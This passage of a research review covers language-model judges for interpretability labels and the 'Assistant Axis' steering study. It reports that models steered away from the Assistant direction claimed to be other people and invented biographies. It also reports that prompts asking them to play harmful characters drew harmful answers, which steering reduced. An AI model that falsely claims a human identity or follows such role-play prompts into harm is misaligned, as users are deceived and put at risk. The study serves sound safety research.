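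The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features and were right 65 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent for the most strongly activating passages. Guessing would give 20 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy across features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs.

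The results depend on which model is the judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27 per cent of the time, and its correlation with the human scores was 0.64. The four larger models agreed with one another (0.85 to 0.91) more than with people (0.77 to 0.84). Some of that gap may be noise, because the human scores came from only 10 to 20 trials per feature and the model scores from 100. But the models may also share tendencies that people lack, and adding more models as judges would not correct those.

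Paulo and Belrose's results support using a strong language model to measure coherence. Like results from other odd-one-out tests, they do not show that the model and a person detect the same pattern. The test also cannot identify a wrong label, because it does not use labels.

Machine judges may be less reliable when they assess the evidence for an explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared two language models with two human annotators, taking the lower score from each pair. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for the quality of descriptions and 0.86 for accuracy on the task, but only 0.48 for whether a plan to validate the explanation was sound. People also agreed with one another less on the last question, so part of the difficulty comes from the question.

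How researchers use a judge can also bias the result. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description fitted passages that activated the feature. Using only those passages favours labels that are too general, as does showing people only the strongest photographs.

Liu and Han found a feature labelled "positive affirmations and encouragement" in a public database. Its activation was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman's enthusiasm for books and travel, 77.0 for the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 for one about a man's enthusiasm for cars and football. All three sentences are positive, so the label does not explain the differences. This shows that the label is incomplete, though three sentences are too few to establish the right one.

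### A named component and a steering test

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to language models, named the leading component by hand and tested the name by steering. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions as each one. A language model checked whether the answers were in character. Lu and colleagues then averaged each character's activations and applied PCA to the averages.

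They named the components by looking at which characters lay at each end. For Llama, the first three were:

| Component | Characters at one end | Characters at the other end | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ghost, hermit, bard | Tutor, reviewer, consultant | Role-playing to Assistant-like |
| 2 | Hive, swarm, egregore (a group mind) | Teenager, amateur, comedian | Collective to individual |
| 3 | Idealist, evangelist, altruist | Robot, mathematician, virus | Passionate to robotic? |

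The question mark is in the original. The first component was similar in all three models, and the characters' positions on it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Later components differed more and were harder to name. A simple check also supported the first component's name. When the models answered as their usual AI assistant, their average activation lay close to one end of that component and nearer the middle of the others.

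For the main steering tests, Lu and colleagues used a direction they called the Assistant Axis instead of the first principal component. They computed it by subtracting the average for the fully played characters from the average for normal answers. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, which puts the two within about 45 degrees. That is very close in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a separate comparison, the two directions were about equally effective for steering, so the evidence extends to the principal component.

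Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. Qwen, for example, invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Keeping the activations at or above a set value on the axis reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in the best settings, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

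A language model also judged which answers were harmful, and it agreed with a person on 91.6 per cent of 200 samples. This sample is four times the size of Shafran and colleagues', but the percentage includes agreement by chance. If both judges had called 80 per cent of the answers harmful, they would have agreed on 68 per cent by chance, and kappa would be 0.74. That level of agreement is good enough to detect a reduction of 60 per cent.

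Steering along the axis changes behaviour roughly as its name predicts, but only the Assistant end has a consistent meaning. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen tended to adopt human personas, Gemma preferred non-human characters and Llama did both. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical. Distance from the Assistant does not measure harmfulness, since an angel and a demon lie about equally far from it but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

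Even "Assistant" may be too narrow a name. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Steering them towards the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and less likely to mention a religious purpose. The label "helpful professional" would predict this as well as "Assistant" does, and it also fits the tutors and reviewers in the table. To test which label fits better, a researcher could compare helpful characters who are plainly human, such as a village doctor, with AI characters who refuse to help.
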